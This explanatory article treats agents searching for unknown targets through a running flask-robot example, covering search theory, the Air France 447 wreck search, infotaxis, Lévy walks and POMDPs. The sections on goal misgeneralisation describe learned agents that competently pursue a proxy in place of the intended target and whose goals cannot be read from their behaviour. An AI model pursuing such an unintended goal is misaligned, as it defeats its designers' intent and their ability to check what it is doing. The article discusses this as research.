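# How goal-directed agents behave in unfamiliar environments when their target is unknown

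## Three ways an agent's target can be unknown

A goal-directed agent is a system that acts as it does because its actions tend to bring about a particular outcome. Either its program picks actions for that effect, or training strengthened whatever behaviour had the effect. Search drones, game-playing programs and language models that operate a computer can all be goal-directed agents. An agent's target is the object, place or state of affairs it is meant to find or bring about. Robotics, naval search planning and machine learning each have a literature on what agents do when the target is unknown, but "unknown" does not mean the same thing in all three fields.

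For example, designers might build a small wheeled robot with a camera and a gripper to find one person's dented red flask, and train it in a mock-up flat. Somebody might then switch it on in an office building the designers never saw, where dozens of people own red flasks.

A robot sent to fetch a red flask may have a good description of it but no information about which room it is in. It may find four red flasks on a shelf and have no instructions that specify which one to take. Or it may move smoothly down a corridor while observers cannot tell what it is heading for, because training may have given it a target other than the flask. A better search plan would help only with the first problem.

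*Personalized Instance-based Navigation Toward User-Specific Objects in Realistic Environments* (Barsellotti, Bigazzi and colleagues, 2024) studies a very similar problem. A simulated robot starts at a random spot in a building it has not seen and must find one personal object, such as a particular teddy bear, among others of the same kind. It succeeds if it chooses to stop within a metre of the right one before its time runs out.

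### The basic terms

The flask robot is the agent. Its environment is everything it senses and acts on, including the corridors, doors, flasks and people who move the flasks, together with the rules that determine the effects of its actions, such as how far a turn of the wheels carries it on carpet. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the standard mathematical form for this. They specify the possible states of the world, the agent's available actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward for each action in each state. For an agent that cannot see the state directly, they add the observations it can receive and the probability of each. In their running example, a robot in an office building sometimes overshoots a turn and sometimes perceives a T-junction as an L-junction.

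A policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. The flask robot's policy might be a page of written instructions, such as "if the camera shows red, drive towards it", or a neural network in which nobody can read any rule. Reward is the number that training pushes a learning agent to maximise. The designers might give the robot one point whenever its gripper closes on the flask and nothing otherwise, and adjust the policy until the robot scores often. The points stand in for what the designers want. Usually nobody awards points in the office building, so the robot runs there on the policy that training produced.

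A belief, in the technical sense, is a set of probabilities over the possible states of the world that the agent revises as it observes more. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a row of four squares. The goal is the third square from the west, and the other three look identical. The robot starts on one of those three with equal probability and tries to move east. This works nine times in ten; otherwise it moves west. At either end of the row, a blocked move leaves it where it is. After the move, the robot does not see the goal, so it must revise the probability that it is on each square.

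- It is on the first square only if its move failed, from the first square or from the second: 1/3 × 0.1 twice over, or about 0.07.
- It is on the second if it started on the first and the move worked: 1/3 × 0.9, or 0.3.
- It is on the fourth if it started there and pushed against the end: again 0.3.

These figures add up to about 0.67 because the robot has ruled out the goal square. Dividing each by the total gives 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If the robot tries to go east again and still doesn't see the goal, the same calculation gives 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The probability becomes concentrated at the eastern end but never reaches 1 there, because any move may have failed. The flask robot can track the flask's location in the same way. A glance into a room that looks empty lowers the probability that the flask is there, but not to zero.

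Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions an agent was designed or trained for and those it meets in use. It can affect what the robot observes (yellower light, more flasks) or the results of its actions (wheels that slip on a polished floor).

A proxy is a feature that occurred with the target in training but may not elsewhere. If the flask in the mock-up flat always stood on a white tray, the tray is a proxy for the flask. An agent that looks for white trays will find the flask in the flat, but the office building has white trays in every kitchen, so there it may go to a tray without the flask.

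### Where the target is

An agent may not know where its target is, as is normal in any search. *Generalized Object Search* (2023) defines object search in robotics as requiring an object, an environment, and a robot that starts without knowing where the object is, must move to perceive things it can't perceive from where it stands, and decides on its actions one after another. A person looking for missing glasses at home faces the same conditions.

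When only the target's location is unknown, the agent would recognise the target on seeing it. The only difficulty is using limited time well by deciding which room to enter first, how long to stay, and when to go back to a room that looked empty. An agent with sound beliefs about where the target might be and a sound search plan can do this well in an entirely new building, if its description of the target is good enough to identify the right object.

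### What counts as the target

That proviso often fails. Sometimes nobody has described the target, as when a player enters a game without instructions and has to work out from events what winning would be. More often somebody has described it, but the description fits several things. In *RoboFind*, Liu, Quan and colleagues (2026) built a four-legged search robot for people who are blind or have low vision. They point out that a request for "a black backpack" can guide a search for backpacks but leaves several plausible matches. Their users cannot tell by looking which backpack is the right one, so the robot needs a way to check identity that does not depend on the person who asked.

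Even a detailed written description may not identify a single target. To get descriptions that would single out each of their 338 objects, Barsellotti and colleagues showed annotators two objects at a time and asked them to describe one in a way that distinguished it from the other. But their categories hold about nineteen objects each on average, and a phrase that distinguishes one flask from a second may still fit a third. They accept that text can be ambiguous and also supply pictures, which are generally clearer, though users will not always have any.

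Some targets are defined by their location rather than their appearance. The chair at one particular desk, for example, may be identical to every other chair in the office. Liu and colleagues treat such objects separately from movable ones like a cup, and require the robot to also detect a stored landmark in the same picture before it accepts a match. Someone has to decide beforehand which kind of object the target is. If they choose wrongly, a robot looking for a flask could search the whole building efficiently and still have no correct place to stop.

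### Which target the agent learned

In this case, the observers don't know the agent's target. In the mock-up flat, a policy that heads for the flask and a policy that heads for white trays earn exactly the same points. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which two versions of a learned system both do well on the training data but behave differently on new data. Which version the designers get depends on the learning method's biases and on chance, such as the random values training starts from. The designers of the flask robot may have rewarded exactly what they wanted and still not know whether it heads for the flask or for white trays.

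Watching the robot does not settle the question either. If the robot drives to a tray by the window, its target may be the flask, which it wrongly believes is there, or it may be the tray, with an accurate map. More generally, *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a world model (the agent's internal account of how its environment responds to actions), so without further assumptions nobody can recover both from behaviour alone, even in principle. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer an agent's objective from its actions, call this partial identifiability, because the evidence narrows the possibilities but leaves more than one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the idea from objectives to world models, and examines which actions remain possible under changed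 conditions given that uncertainty.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) defends the more radical position that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. If that is right, "the target the robot learned" may not refer to any fact inside the robot. Shah and colleagues avoid some of this problem by using a weaker definition, under which behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing that task well. Behaviour can be consistent with several goals at once, and the system need not represent or desire any of them. This definition is enough to test whether the robot still behaves like a flask-finder in a new building, but if it does not, the definition will not always identify a single goal that fits what it does instead.

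### Missed targets, false alarms and systematic errors

Even a robot with the right target and a precise description has to judge each flask through an imperfect camera. If it looks straight at the right flask and drives on, the error is a miss. If it stops at a colleague's flask and reports success, the error is a false alarm. In signal detection theory, the statistical account of such yes-or-no judgements, accepting the right flask is a hit and passing over a wrong one is a correct rejection. *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* explains that the decision-maker reports a signal whenever the internal evidence exceeds a criterion. With a lower criterion, the robot misses fewer right flasks but accepts more wrong ones. No criterion removes both errors as long as the right flask and its lookalikes produce overlapping evidence.

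Liu and colleagues use a similarity score for this criterion. Their robot compares a candidate with stored pictures of the target and requires a score of at least 0.6, a value they set by trial. They count runs that end at the wrong object ("false successes") separately from runs that have not finished after ten minutes (timeouts). This distinction is worth keeping because a false success ends the search and so prevents the robot from finding the target later.

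Dobbie (1974), in *Search Procedures in the Presence of False Contacts*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, distinguishes false alarms caused by real objects from those caused by noise. A crew listening for a submarine may pick up a real object, such as a wreck, a seamount or a whale, or a fluctuation in its own equipment or in the water. For the flask robot, the equivalents are another person's flask and a red flicker in the image. Once the robot has inspected the other flask, it can record the spot and skip it next time, but it can't do this for the flicker because there is no object to record.

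Third, a reading can be wrong in the same way every time. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) call an error systematic if it comes from a deterministic process that one could in theory model and correct, such as bad calibration, and random if no model can predict it. A systematic error can cause misses or false alarms, and repeating the reading does not expose it. If the corridor lamps make orange flasks look red, an orange flask will look red in all ten pictures an agent takes of it. Averaging the pictures removes the flicker but not the effect of the lamps.

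Gammelli and colleagues add that the distinction blurs once a robot starts to move, since measurement conditions then change from place to place, partly because of the robot's own motion. Engineers can measure a sensor's range or speed on a laboratory bench and extrapolate, but its accuracy and cross-sensitivity (its response to things it is not there to measure) depend on the surroundings. A magnetic compass, for example, can react so strongly to iron in building materials that it is often useless in some indoor environments. Engineers cannot test a sensor in advance in a building nobody has visited.

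### Incompetence and competence at the wrong thing

Under distribution shift, a trained agent can fail in two different ways. One is a capability failure, in which the agent no longer acts competently towards any goal. For example, the flask robot may treat glass partitions as open space, run into them and spend hours turning in a corner.

In goal misgeneralisation, the agent stays competent but pursues something other than the intended target. The robot can still navigate in the new building. It steers around the partitions, finds the nearest kitchen, goes to the white tray and brings back the sugar bowl, which is not what its designers wanted.

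Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, name two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must track the intended goal during training but diverge from it afterwards. They note that a system may still learn the intended goal when both conditions hold. If it learns the proxy instead, they expect that the proxy was easier to learn, either because it depends on simpler features or because it offers more frequent success.

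Whether a failure counts as goal misgeneralisation or as a capability failure depends on the definition. Langosco and colleagues count it as goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns little reward in the new environment but its path looks more like the pursuit of some objective than the output of an unoptimised mechanism. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task there. If the robot could not tell the right flask from the others in the building's light, its efficient trips to white trays would be goal misgeneralisation under Langosco and colleagues' definition and a capability failure under Shah and colleagues'.

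This distinction affects how to repair the agent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent should make fewer mistakes if it predicts the effects of its actions better, but if it evaluates outcomes by the wrong standard, better prediction may only make it plan more competently towards the wrong goal. For example, a more accurate map would bring the flask robot to the sugar bowl sooner. Returning with the wrong object does not identify the fault, because a camera error, a loose description and a learned proxy can each lead the robot to bring back the same sugar bowl or the same stranger's flask.

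### What each kind of evidence can show

Theorists can prove that a way of searching or deciding is the best one for a world that satisfies their assumptions. Kaelbling and colleagues assume "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics", which nobody has for a building the designers never saw, and Dobbie observed in 1974 that search theory had developed almost entirely without explicit attention to false contacts. Experimenters can move the flask, change nothing else and repeat the run a hundred times, so they can show that the move caused the failure. They can't learn from this how often such conditions arise outside the laboratory, and they may not learn what the agent was pursuing. Langosco and colleagues concede that the objectives they suggest for their agents might not be the only ones that fit. Accident investigators study a real machine in real surroundings and can often reconstruct,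 second by second, what it sensed and did. But they study runs that ended badly, usually one at a time, and the same misreading may have done no harm on many other days. Incident reports tend to appear sooner and cover newer systems, including language-model agents, and they can establish that a behaviour has occurred in use. However, the reporter is often the company that built or ran the system, and it decides what to disclose. Unless somebody has also counted the uneventful runs, a report doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs.

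## Theory: where to search when the location is unknown

Search theory concerns an agent that would recognise its target but does not know where it is. Bernard Koopman developed it for the US Navy during the Second World War, when the targets were often submarines, and set it out in a 1946 report, *Search and Screening*. The approach that grew out of his work uses two numbers for each place the agent could look. The first, p, is the probability that the target is there, and the second, d, is the detection probability, the chance that a search of that place finds the target if it is there. For the flask robot, d might be 0.95 for a quick look round a bare meeting room and 0.3 for the same look round a crowded storeroom.

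Searching a place succeeds with probability p × d, where p is the probability that the target is there and d is the probability that the agent notices it if it is. If some places take more effort to search than others, the agent divides p × d by the effort and searches the place with the highest result. David Blackwell proved that this rule finds a stationary target with the least expected effort, provided that the effort a search takes doesn't depend on where the agent searched before.

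A failed search is also evidence. Suppose the target is in a place with probability p, and a search there would find it with probability d if it were there. If the search fails, the probability of that place falls from p to p(1 − d)/(1 − pd) by Bayes' rule. The agent divides the probability of every other place by 1 − pd, the probability that the search would fail, so those probabilities rise.

### A worked case with three areas

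Suppose that areas A, B and C hold the target with probabilities 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18, and that their detection probabilities are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. The target is in none of them with probability 0.10. Every search takes the same effort, and the agent never mistakes anything else for the target.

A is the likeliest area, but the agent should start with B. A search of B succeeds with probability 0.27 × 0.8 = 0.216, against 0.18 for A and 0.162 for C. If every search fails, the belief changes as follows (rounded to whole percentages):

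| Search | Chance of success | A afterwards | B afterwards | C afterwards | None of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any search | – | 45% | 27% | 18% | 10% |
| 1: area B | 22% | 57% | 7% | 23% | 13% |
| 2: area A | 23% | 45% | 9% | 30% | 17% |
| 3: area C | 27% | 61% | 12% | 4% | 23% |

A remains the most likely area even after a failed search, because a search there misses the target six times in ten when the target is present. Under the rule, the agent next searches A twice more, then B, then A again. If those searches also fail, the probability that the target is in none of the areas reaches 53% after the seventh search.

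An agent that gives this last possibility no weight starts with 50% on A, 30% on B and 20% on C. After the same three failures it has 79% on A, 16% on B and 5% on C, so the failures have made it more confident in A. Further failures will never lead it to conclude that it is looking in the wrong place, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability, and a prior of zero stays zero.

Even the first agent needs more than the search rule, which only selects places to search and so never selects "none of them". Somebody has to decide how probable "none of them" must be before the agent should stop or widen the area.

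### Air France 447

The worked case treats d as known, but the searchers for Air France Flight 447 had to estimate it, and much depended on one estimate. The aircraft disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes the hunt for the wreck, which lay about 14,000 feet down. The BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, asked Stone and colleagues for a probability map in July 2010, after a year of failed searches.

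The aircraft had reported its position by satellite every ten minutes, and the BEA calculated that it must have hit the water within 40 nautical miles of the last report. The two flight recorders each carried a beacon designed to emit a sound on contact with water. Two ships listened for 31 days, mainly along the planned route, and heard nothing. In August 2009 the BEA switched to sonar and chose a rectangle south of the last known position, partly because the ships had not listened there. In 2010 sonar teams tried another rectangle, to the north and west. Oceanographers had recommended it after tracing the drift of bodies and debris backwards, and described it as a 95% confidence zone. The teams found nothing there or in the area to its south and west.

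Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, confirms that the wreck was in water the ships had already covered and adds that working beacons would very probably have led them to it. The BEA later recovered one recorder with its beacon attached, but the beacon gave no signal when connected to a charged battery. The lack of a signal during the search had counted as evidence against the right area, and in August 2009 it helped steer the sonar elsewhere.

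Stone and colleagues began with a weighted mixture of three maps: 35% for a uniform spread over the 40-mile circle, 35% for a map based on nine earlier crashes in which crews lost control at cruising altitude, and 30% for their own reverse-drift calculation. Then they applied the update rule to each failed search in turn. Aircraft and ships had found no debris for nearly six days at the start, which seemed so unlikely that the analysts put a 70% probability on that search having been ineffective for some unknown reason.

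The analysts estimated that the ships had a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within 1,730 metres, and that a beacon had an 80% chance of surviving a crash. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was 92%. If they were so close together that both survived or neither did, the chance was 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The analysts gave the second case three-quarters of the weight, which made the overall chance 77%. The failed listening search therefore cut the weight of each covered location to 23% of its earlier value, before rescaling. Assuming the beacons were working would have cut it to 10%.

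On the resulting map, the centre of the circle still had a high probability. The 2011 search started there and found the wreck within a week. The analysts had also drawn a second map assuming that both beacons had failed, and the wreck lay in one of its high-probability areas. The BEA used the first map to plan the search, and that map already allowed for some chance of beacon failure.

Stone and colleagues write that they should have calculated the probabilities of beacon failure and of location jointly. In a simplified example with invented proportions, the wreck is equally likely to be inside or outside the area that the ships covered, and both beacons are dead with probability 0.2. If a beacon is working in the covered area, the ships detect it with probability 0.9. After the ships hear nothing, the probability that the wreck is in the covered area falls from 50% to 22%, and the probability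 that both beacons are dead rises from 20% to 31%. If a sonar search of everything outside, with a detection probability of 0.9, also fails, these probabilities rise to 74% and 58%. Each failed search elsewhere makes it more likely that the beacons were dead and that the wreck is in the covered area. A planner who had already ruled out that area could not make this correction.

Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, makes the same point about the real search: the planners would not have found the wreck if they had ruled out the area as already searched. He also asks whether a Bayesian analysis of the drift data alone would have picked a different rectangle in 2010, which is hard to tell. Stone and colleagues estimate that the lack of a Bayesian plan that year delayed the discovery by up to a year, but they are assessing their own method on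 a single case. Data from nine earlier crashes may also have contributed to the success, since they favoured the centre of the 40-mile circle before any updating. The wreck was inside that circle, but the analysts gave zero probability to everything outside it, so their map could never have shown a wreck there.

### Searching by faint cues

A sonar search for a wreck on the sea floor reveals almost nothing about the wreck's location until the sonar detects it. Other searches provide cues along the way. A moth looking for a mate, or a robot looking for a gas leak, can smell the source from a distance. In still air, it could move towards where the smell is stronger. But turbulence breaks the plume into scattered patches with clean air between them, so the agent gets an occasional whiff, then nothing for a long time, and has no gradient to follow.

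Vergassola and colleagues proposed a search method called infotaxis in 2007. *Searching for a source without gradients* (Loisy and Eloy, 2021) describes it and tests it systematically. The agent moves one grid square at a time and at each step detects some number of odour particles, usually none. The average number of detections is higher near the source, and the agent knows exactly how it depends on distance. After each step, the agent updates its belief about where the source is. Even a step without a detection makes nearby squares less likely to contain the source.

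To choose a move, the agent calculates the entropy of its belief, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures how uncertain it is about the location. Eight equally likely squares give 3 bits, two give 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. For each neighbouring square, the agent lists what it might observe there, works out the belief that would follow from each observation, and averages the entropies of those beliefs, weighted by the probability of each observation. It then moves to the square with the lowest average. This method is based on the intuition that information arrives faster near the source, so an agent that pursues information should end up there.

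The search rule from the three-area case, which always maximises the chance of finding the source on the next step, does badly here when detections are few. Loisy and Eloy tested it and three other simple rules, and all four typically failed to find the source in more than 1% of searches, sometimes in more than 10%. The agent can only move to an adjacent square, but what it smells there changes its belief about distant squares, so a move can be useful even if the source is almost certainly not in the next square.

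Infotaxis failed in fewer than one search in a thousand under almost all the conditions Loisy and Eloy simulated. The exceptions occur when the source is strong and the area small, because the agent can then work out the exact location from a distance. Its entropy is then zero and no move can reduce it further, so the agent may wander without ever going to the source. This failure is possible because infotaxis minimises uncertainty, while its designers wanted a short search. Loisy and Eloy note that an extra instruction to go to a known location would fix it.

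Measuring how much time infotaxis loses this way would require comparing it with the best possible policy, which nobody can compute exactly. On a grid of 10 by 10 squares, a search of 100 steps has more possible beliefs than the observable universe has atoms. Loisy and Eloy instead trained neural networks by trial and error and enlarged them until the results stopped improving, which they call a good indication of near-optimality, though not a proof. Compared with infotaxis, the trained policies cut the average search time by 20 to 50% on a line and by 5 to 15% on a flat grid. A simple variant of infotaxis did almost as well. It adds the expected distance to the source to the measure of uncertainty, which gives the agent a reason to approach. In three dimensions, where they trained no networks, this variant saved only 2 to 3%. When the source is very faint on a flat grid, an agent using the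 variant can spiral outwards for a while, then return to the centre and stay trapped there.

These results are for an agent with a perfect memory and a correct model of how the odour spreads. The searches also begin with a detection, so the agent already knows a source is nearby. Loisy and Eloy don't think it plausible that moths perform infotaxis in this form.

### No probabilities to start from

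The methods so far all begin with a set of probabilities. For a lost airliner, analysts can build one from earlier crashes and satellite reports. An agent in a building it knows nothing about may have no such evidence, but it can still choose a plan that limits how bad the worst case can be.

The standard example is the linear search problem. A robot stands in a very long corridor with a target somewhere along it, at least a metre away. The robot doesn't know how far away the target is or in which direction, and it notices the target only on reaching it. If it picks one direction and keeps going, it may never find the target. If it alternates directions and goes one metre further each time, the total distance it walks grows with the square of the distance to the target.

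Anatole Beck and Donald Newman showed in 1970 that the best worst-case plan is to double the distance at each turn. The robot goes one metre to the right and back, two to the left and back, four to the right and back, and so on. This plan does worst when the target is just beyond a turning point. If the target is 17 metres to the right, the robot turns at 16 metres, walks back, goes 32 metres to the left, returns, and then reaches it. It has walked 2 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32) + 17 = 143 metres, or 8.4 times the direct route.

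In general, let x be the distance at which the robot turned back just short of the target. Its outward trips up to and including that one add up to less than 2x, and the next trip, on the wrong side, adds another 2x. The robot walks each of these out and back, which comes to just under 8x, and then walks about x more to reach the target. The total is at most nine times the direct distance.

If the robot multiplies the distance by r at each turn, the same sum gives a worst case of 1 + 2r²/(r − 1). This is lowest at r = 2, where it equals 9, and rises to 10 at r = 1.5 and r = 3. The guarantee depends on the minimum distance to the target, though. If the target could be one centimetre to the left, a first trip of one metre to the right could make the search 201 times as long as necessary.

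A robot that varies its plan at random can lower the expected worst case from 9 to about 4.6, because no single location is then the worst for every version of the plan. Search games, which Rufus Isaacs introduced in *Differential Games* (1965), extend this reasoning to a target that hides to prolong the search.

Suppose the corridor is a closed loop of 100 metres. If the robot always goes clockwise, a hider who knows this can stand just behind the starting point, so that the robot travels almost 100 metres before finding them. If the robot tosses a coin to choose its direction, it finds a hider x metres clockwise from the start after either x or 100 − x metres, which averages 50 for any hiding place. No strategy can guarantee a lower average, because a hider who picks a spot uniformly at random makes any searcher travel at least 50 metres on average.

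The same idea works in some larger buildings, where the robot's best strategy is to plan the shortest round trip that covers every passage and pick its direction at random. This fails in a layout that looks very simple, with two junctions joined by three passages, where the best strategy is complicated. In other games the target also moves, so a place the robot has just searched may not stay empty.

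A robot that plans for the worst possible location will spend time in places where the flask is unlikely to be, even though nobody is hiding it. Using probabilities that are roughly right usually makes the search faster on average. But if the probabilities are bad, the robot can spend hours at the wrong end of the building, while the worst-case guarantee holds without them.

### The dispute over Lévy walks

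Even the doubling plan requires the agent to remember where it turned. Physicists and ecologists have studied how well an agent can search without memory, by moving at random. The main strategy they consider is the Lévy walk, which consists of many short moves and a few very long ones, each in a random direction. The probability of a move of length ℓ falls off as 1/ℓ^μ, where μ is greater than 1 and at most 3. The path is almost straight when μ is near 1, and becomes more local and turns more often as μ approaches 3. When μ is 2, the inverse-square case, moves longer than 100 metres are a tenth as common as moves longer than 10 metres. According to *Current status and future directions of Lévy walk research*, the early argument for Lévy walks was that they waste less time on ground the searcher has already crossed.

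Viswanathan and colleagues claimed in 1999 that the inverse-square walk is the best of the family when targets are sparse and the searcher can revisit them. Many biologists then looked for the pattern in animals, expecting natural selection to have produced it. The best-known evidence dated from 1992, when researchers attached loggers to the legs of five wandering albatrosses on Bird Island, South Georgia, to record when the birds were wet. They counted each dry spell as a flight, and the 363 flights seemed to follow an inverse-square law.

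Edwards, Phillips and colleagues (2007), in *Revisiting Lévy flight search patterns of wandering albatrosses, bumblebees and deer*, found that the very long flights in the original albatross study were spurious. A logger is dry while the bird flies, but also while it sits on its nest. On one trip the first "flight" lasted 46 hours, but satellite data showed that the bird was on the island for the first 41. After Edwards and colleagues removed such periods, the longest flight fell from 99 hours to 20 and the inverse-square pattern disappeared. The pattern was also absent from 1,416 flights recorded by newer, more precise loggers. Viswanathan, who had led the original study, co-wrote the correction. However, *Lévy patterns in seabirds are multifaceted describing both spatial and temporal patterning* cites later analyses as strong evidence that albatrosses do perform Lévy flights, with the pattern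 in flight durations appearing when food is scarce.

The albatross data could not settle whether the mathematical claim was true. Levernier, Textor and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse square Lévy walks are not optimal search strategies for d≥2*, accepted it in one dimension but rejected it in two or more, which covers nearly every real search. Buldyrev, Raposo and colleagues (2021) defended the original claim in *Comment on “Inverse Square Lévy Walks are not Optimal Search Strategies for d ≥ 2”*. They summarise the objections as follows: the rate at which the walker finds targets rises in direct proportion to target density whatever the exponent, and choosing the best exponent improves that rate only by a limited factor, however rare the targets. They reply that the 1999 claim was about a walker that restarts right beside the target it has just found and can very probably find it again.

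Caramês, Matos and colleagues (2026; first published in a journal in 2022) support this defence with a simpler model in *Lévy walkers inside spherical shells with absorbing boundaries*. They put the walker in a ring whose inner edge represents the last target and whose outer edge represents all the others. When the walker starts extremely close to the inner edge, the inverse-square walk reaches an edge fastest. With a lower exponent, the walker's first move too often carries it far from the nearby target, and with a higher one it spends too long retracing its path. Caramês and colleagues concede that there is still no rigorous proof for scattered targets in two or more dimensions.

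Both sides can be right because they discuss different conditions. But the 1999 claim depends on the walker restarting arbitrarily close to its last target, and a walker that could choose to do that would do better to stay on the target and find it again at once. Such a walker is not a good model of an agent that has yet to find its target for the first time.

A different argument for the inverse-square walk does apply to such an agent. In *Intermittent inverse-square Lévy walks are optimal for finding targets of all sizes*, Guinard and Korman (2021) considered a searcher looking for a single target of unknown size in a finite flat area, able to detect it only when paused between moves. If the area is n and the target's diameter is D, even a searcher with unlimited memory that knows the target's size and shape needs time proportional to n/D, because about n/D² separate patches could contain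 the target and reaching each new patch requires a journey of at least D.

Guinard and Korman proved that the inverse-square walk comes within a factor of log³ n of this limit for every target size. Walks with a lower exponent are much slower to find small targets because their moves are too long, and walks with a higher exponent are much slower to find large ones because they take too long to reach distant ground. A Lévy walk with another exponent can do as well only if the exponent is chosen to suit the target's size. The inverse-square walk works for all sizes because, on average, it covers the same total distance in moves of 1 to 2 metres as in moves of 2 to 4 metres, 4 to 8 metres, and so on.

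The proven factor is too loose to be of much practical use on its own, since log³ n is nearly 1,500 for a square 300 units on a side. In Guinard and Korman's simulations on a square of that size, the walk did much better, finding disc-shaped targets in a time close to 2n/(D + 1) and lines in about twice that. The result also depends on the searcher detecting targets poorly while moving. When the simulated searcher could detect them perfectly on the move, nearly straight paths were fastest for every size of target. A robot whose camera works well while moving would therefore gain nothing from an inverse-square walk, but a drone that has to hover before it can see might.

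Stromieri, Natale and Korman (2026) have since extended the proof to three dimensions, where the target's shape matters as well as its size. For a convex target, the shortest achievable search time is proportional to the volume of the search space divided by the target's surface area. The inverse-square walk is again the only walk in the family that stays close to the optimum across a broad range of targets. Walks with a lower exponent are slow to find targets with a large surface area relative to their volume, such as thin sheets, while walks with a higher exponent do very well on large elongated targets.

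## Theory: how to act on ambiguous or misleading readings

The search rules above assume that the agent never mistakes anything else for its target. In an office building, the flask robot will often see a patch of red at the far end of a corridor and have to decide whether to fetch it, ignore it or drive closer for a better view. The model of states, actions, observations and rewards described earlier, called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), covers such decisions. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

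### Looking again has a price

Each step in a POMDP goes as follows:

1. The world is in some hidden state s, to which the agent's belief gives the probability b(s).
2. The agent's policy selects an action a on the basis of that belief.
3. The action earns a reward R(s, a), and the world moves to a state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′).
4. The agent makes an observation o. The probability of that observation, O(s′, a, o), depends on the new state and on the action.
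5. The agent multiplies O(s′, a, o) by the sum of T(s, a, s′) b(s) over all the old states s. It does this for every s′ and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the new belief.

As Kaelbling and colleagues explain, a correctly computed belief contains everything in the agent's history that could help it choose an action, so the agent doesn't need to store the history. The model treats actions that gather information like any others, because any action can affect both the agent's progress and what it knows. Stopping to ask the way takes time, and crashing into a wall can reveal that a corridor is a dead end. For the flask robot, driving closer to the red patch uses time and battery, and the benefit comes later, if a more certain belief leads to a better choice. The robot should take another look when the expected benefit outweighs the time and battery used.

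Finding the best policy exactly is practical only for small problems, because a plan must specify an action for every observation the agent might make along the way. With three actions and two possible observations, there are 27 plans for two steps and more than 14 million for four. Kaelbling and colleagues save work by discarding plans that are not the best for any belief, but large problems still require approximations.

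### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the penalty for gathering information with an agent that faces two closed doors. A tiger is behind one and a reward is behind the other, and at first both arrangements are equally likely. The agent gains 10 points for opening the safe door, loses 100 for opening the tiger's door, and loses 1 each time it listens. When it listens, it hears the tiger behind the correct door 85% of the time and behind the wrong door the other 15%.

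If the agent listens once and hears the tiger on the left, the tiger is there with probability 0.85. Opening the right-hand door is then worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average, so the agent should leave it shut even though the tiger is probably on the left. Opening it has a positive expected value only if the probability that the tiger is on the left is above 100/110, or about 0.91.

If the agent hears the tiger on the left a second time, the probability that it is there rises to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. Opening the right-hand door now has an expected reward of 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100, or about +6.7, before subtracting the penalty for listening. If the second reading disagrees with the first, the two cancel and the probability returns to 50%.

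In the original problem, the tiger moves to a random door after each opening and the game continues, with later rewards counting for less. The best policy is to keep listening until one side has two more readings than the other. In a single round without discounting, waiting for a lead of three is better because extra listening doesn't delay future rounds. The average reward after listening penalties is about 5.2, compared with 4.0 for a lead of two.

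If listening is right only 65% of the time, the best policy in the repeated game requires a lead of five readings before opening a door. Reaching that lead takes about 15 readings on average, and their total penalty exceeds the reward for opening the safe door. An agent that could walk away should do so, but the problem doesn't include that option.

### Noisy and misleading readings

Now suppose the room has a fixed echo. The first reading is still right 85% of the time, but every later reading repeats it, even when it is wrong. After two readings, the tiger is on the indicated side with probability 0.85, as it was after one, and opening the other door is still worth −6.5. An agent that treats the readings as independent calculates a value of +6.7 and opens the door.

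The agent did the arithmetic correctly but used the wrong observation probabilities, so the echo made its beliefs differ from the true probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues remark that a POMDP agent "appears to be rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states", but explain that this does no harm if the agent has a correct model of the world, because its beliefs then match the true probabilities.

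An agent can reduce the random error in a noisy reading by repeating it, though this takes time or other resources. Repetition doesn't help with a misleading reading, because the error is systematic, like the one from the corridor lamps, and each repeat makes the agent more confident in the mistake. An agent that knows an echo is distorting what it hears should not listen again. It needs evidence whose errors have a different cause, such as a look through the keyhole.

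Often the agent won't know whether there is an echo. The table shows what opening the apparently safe door is worth, before listening costs, when all the readings so far agree:

| Readings that agree | No echo | Certain echo | 10% chance of an echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.5 | −6.5 | −6.5 |
| 2 | +6.7 | −6.5 | +5.0 |
| 4 | +9.9 | −6.5 | +7.0 |
| 10 | +10.0 | −6.5 | +4.0 |
| 20 | +10.0 | −6.5 | −2.2 |

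If there is a 10% chance of an echo, the first few agreeing readings make opening the door more attractive, because they are probably independent. But 20 independent readings would all agree less than 4% of the time, whereas echoed readings always agree. After 20 agreeing readings, the probability of an echo has risen from 10% to 74%, and the agent should leave the door shut.

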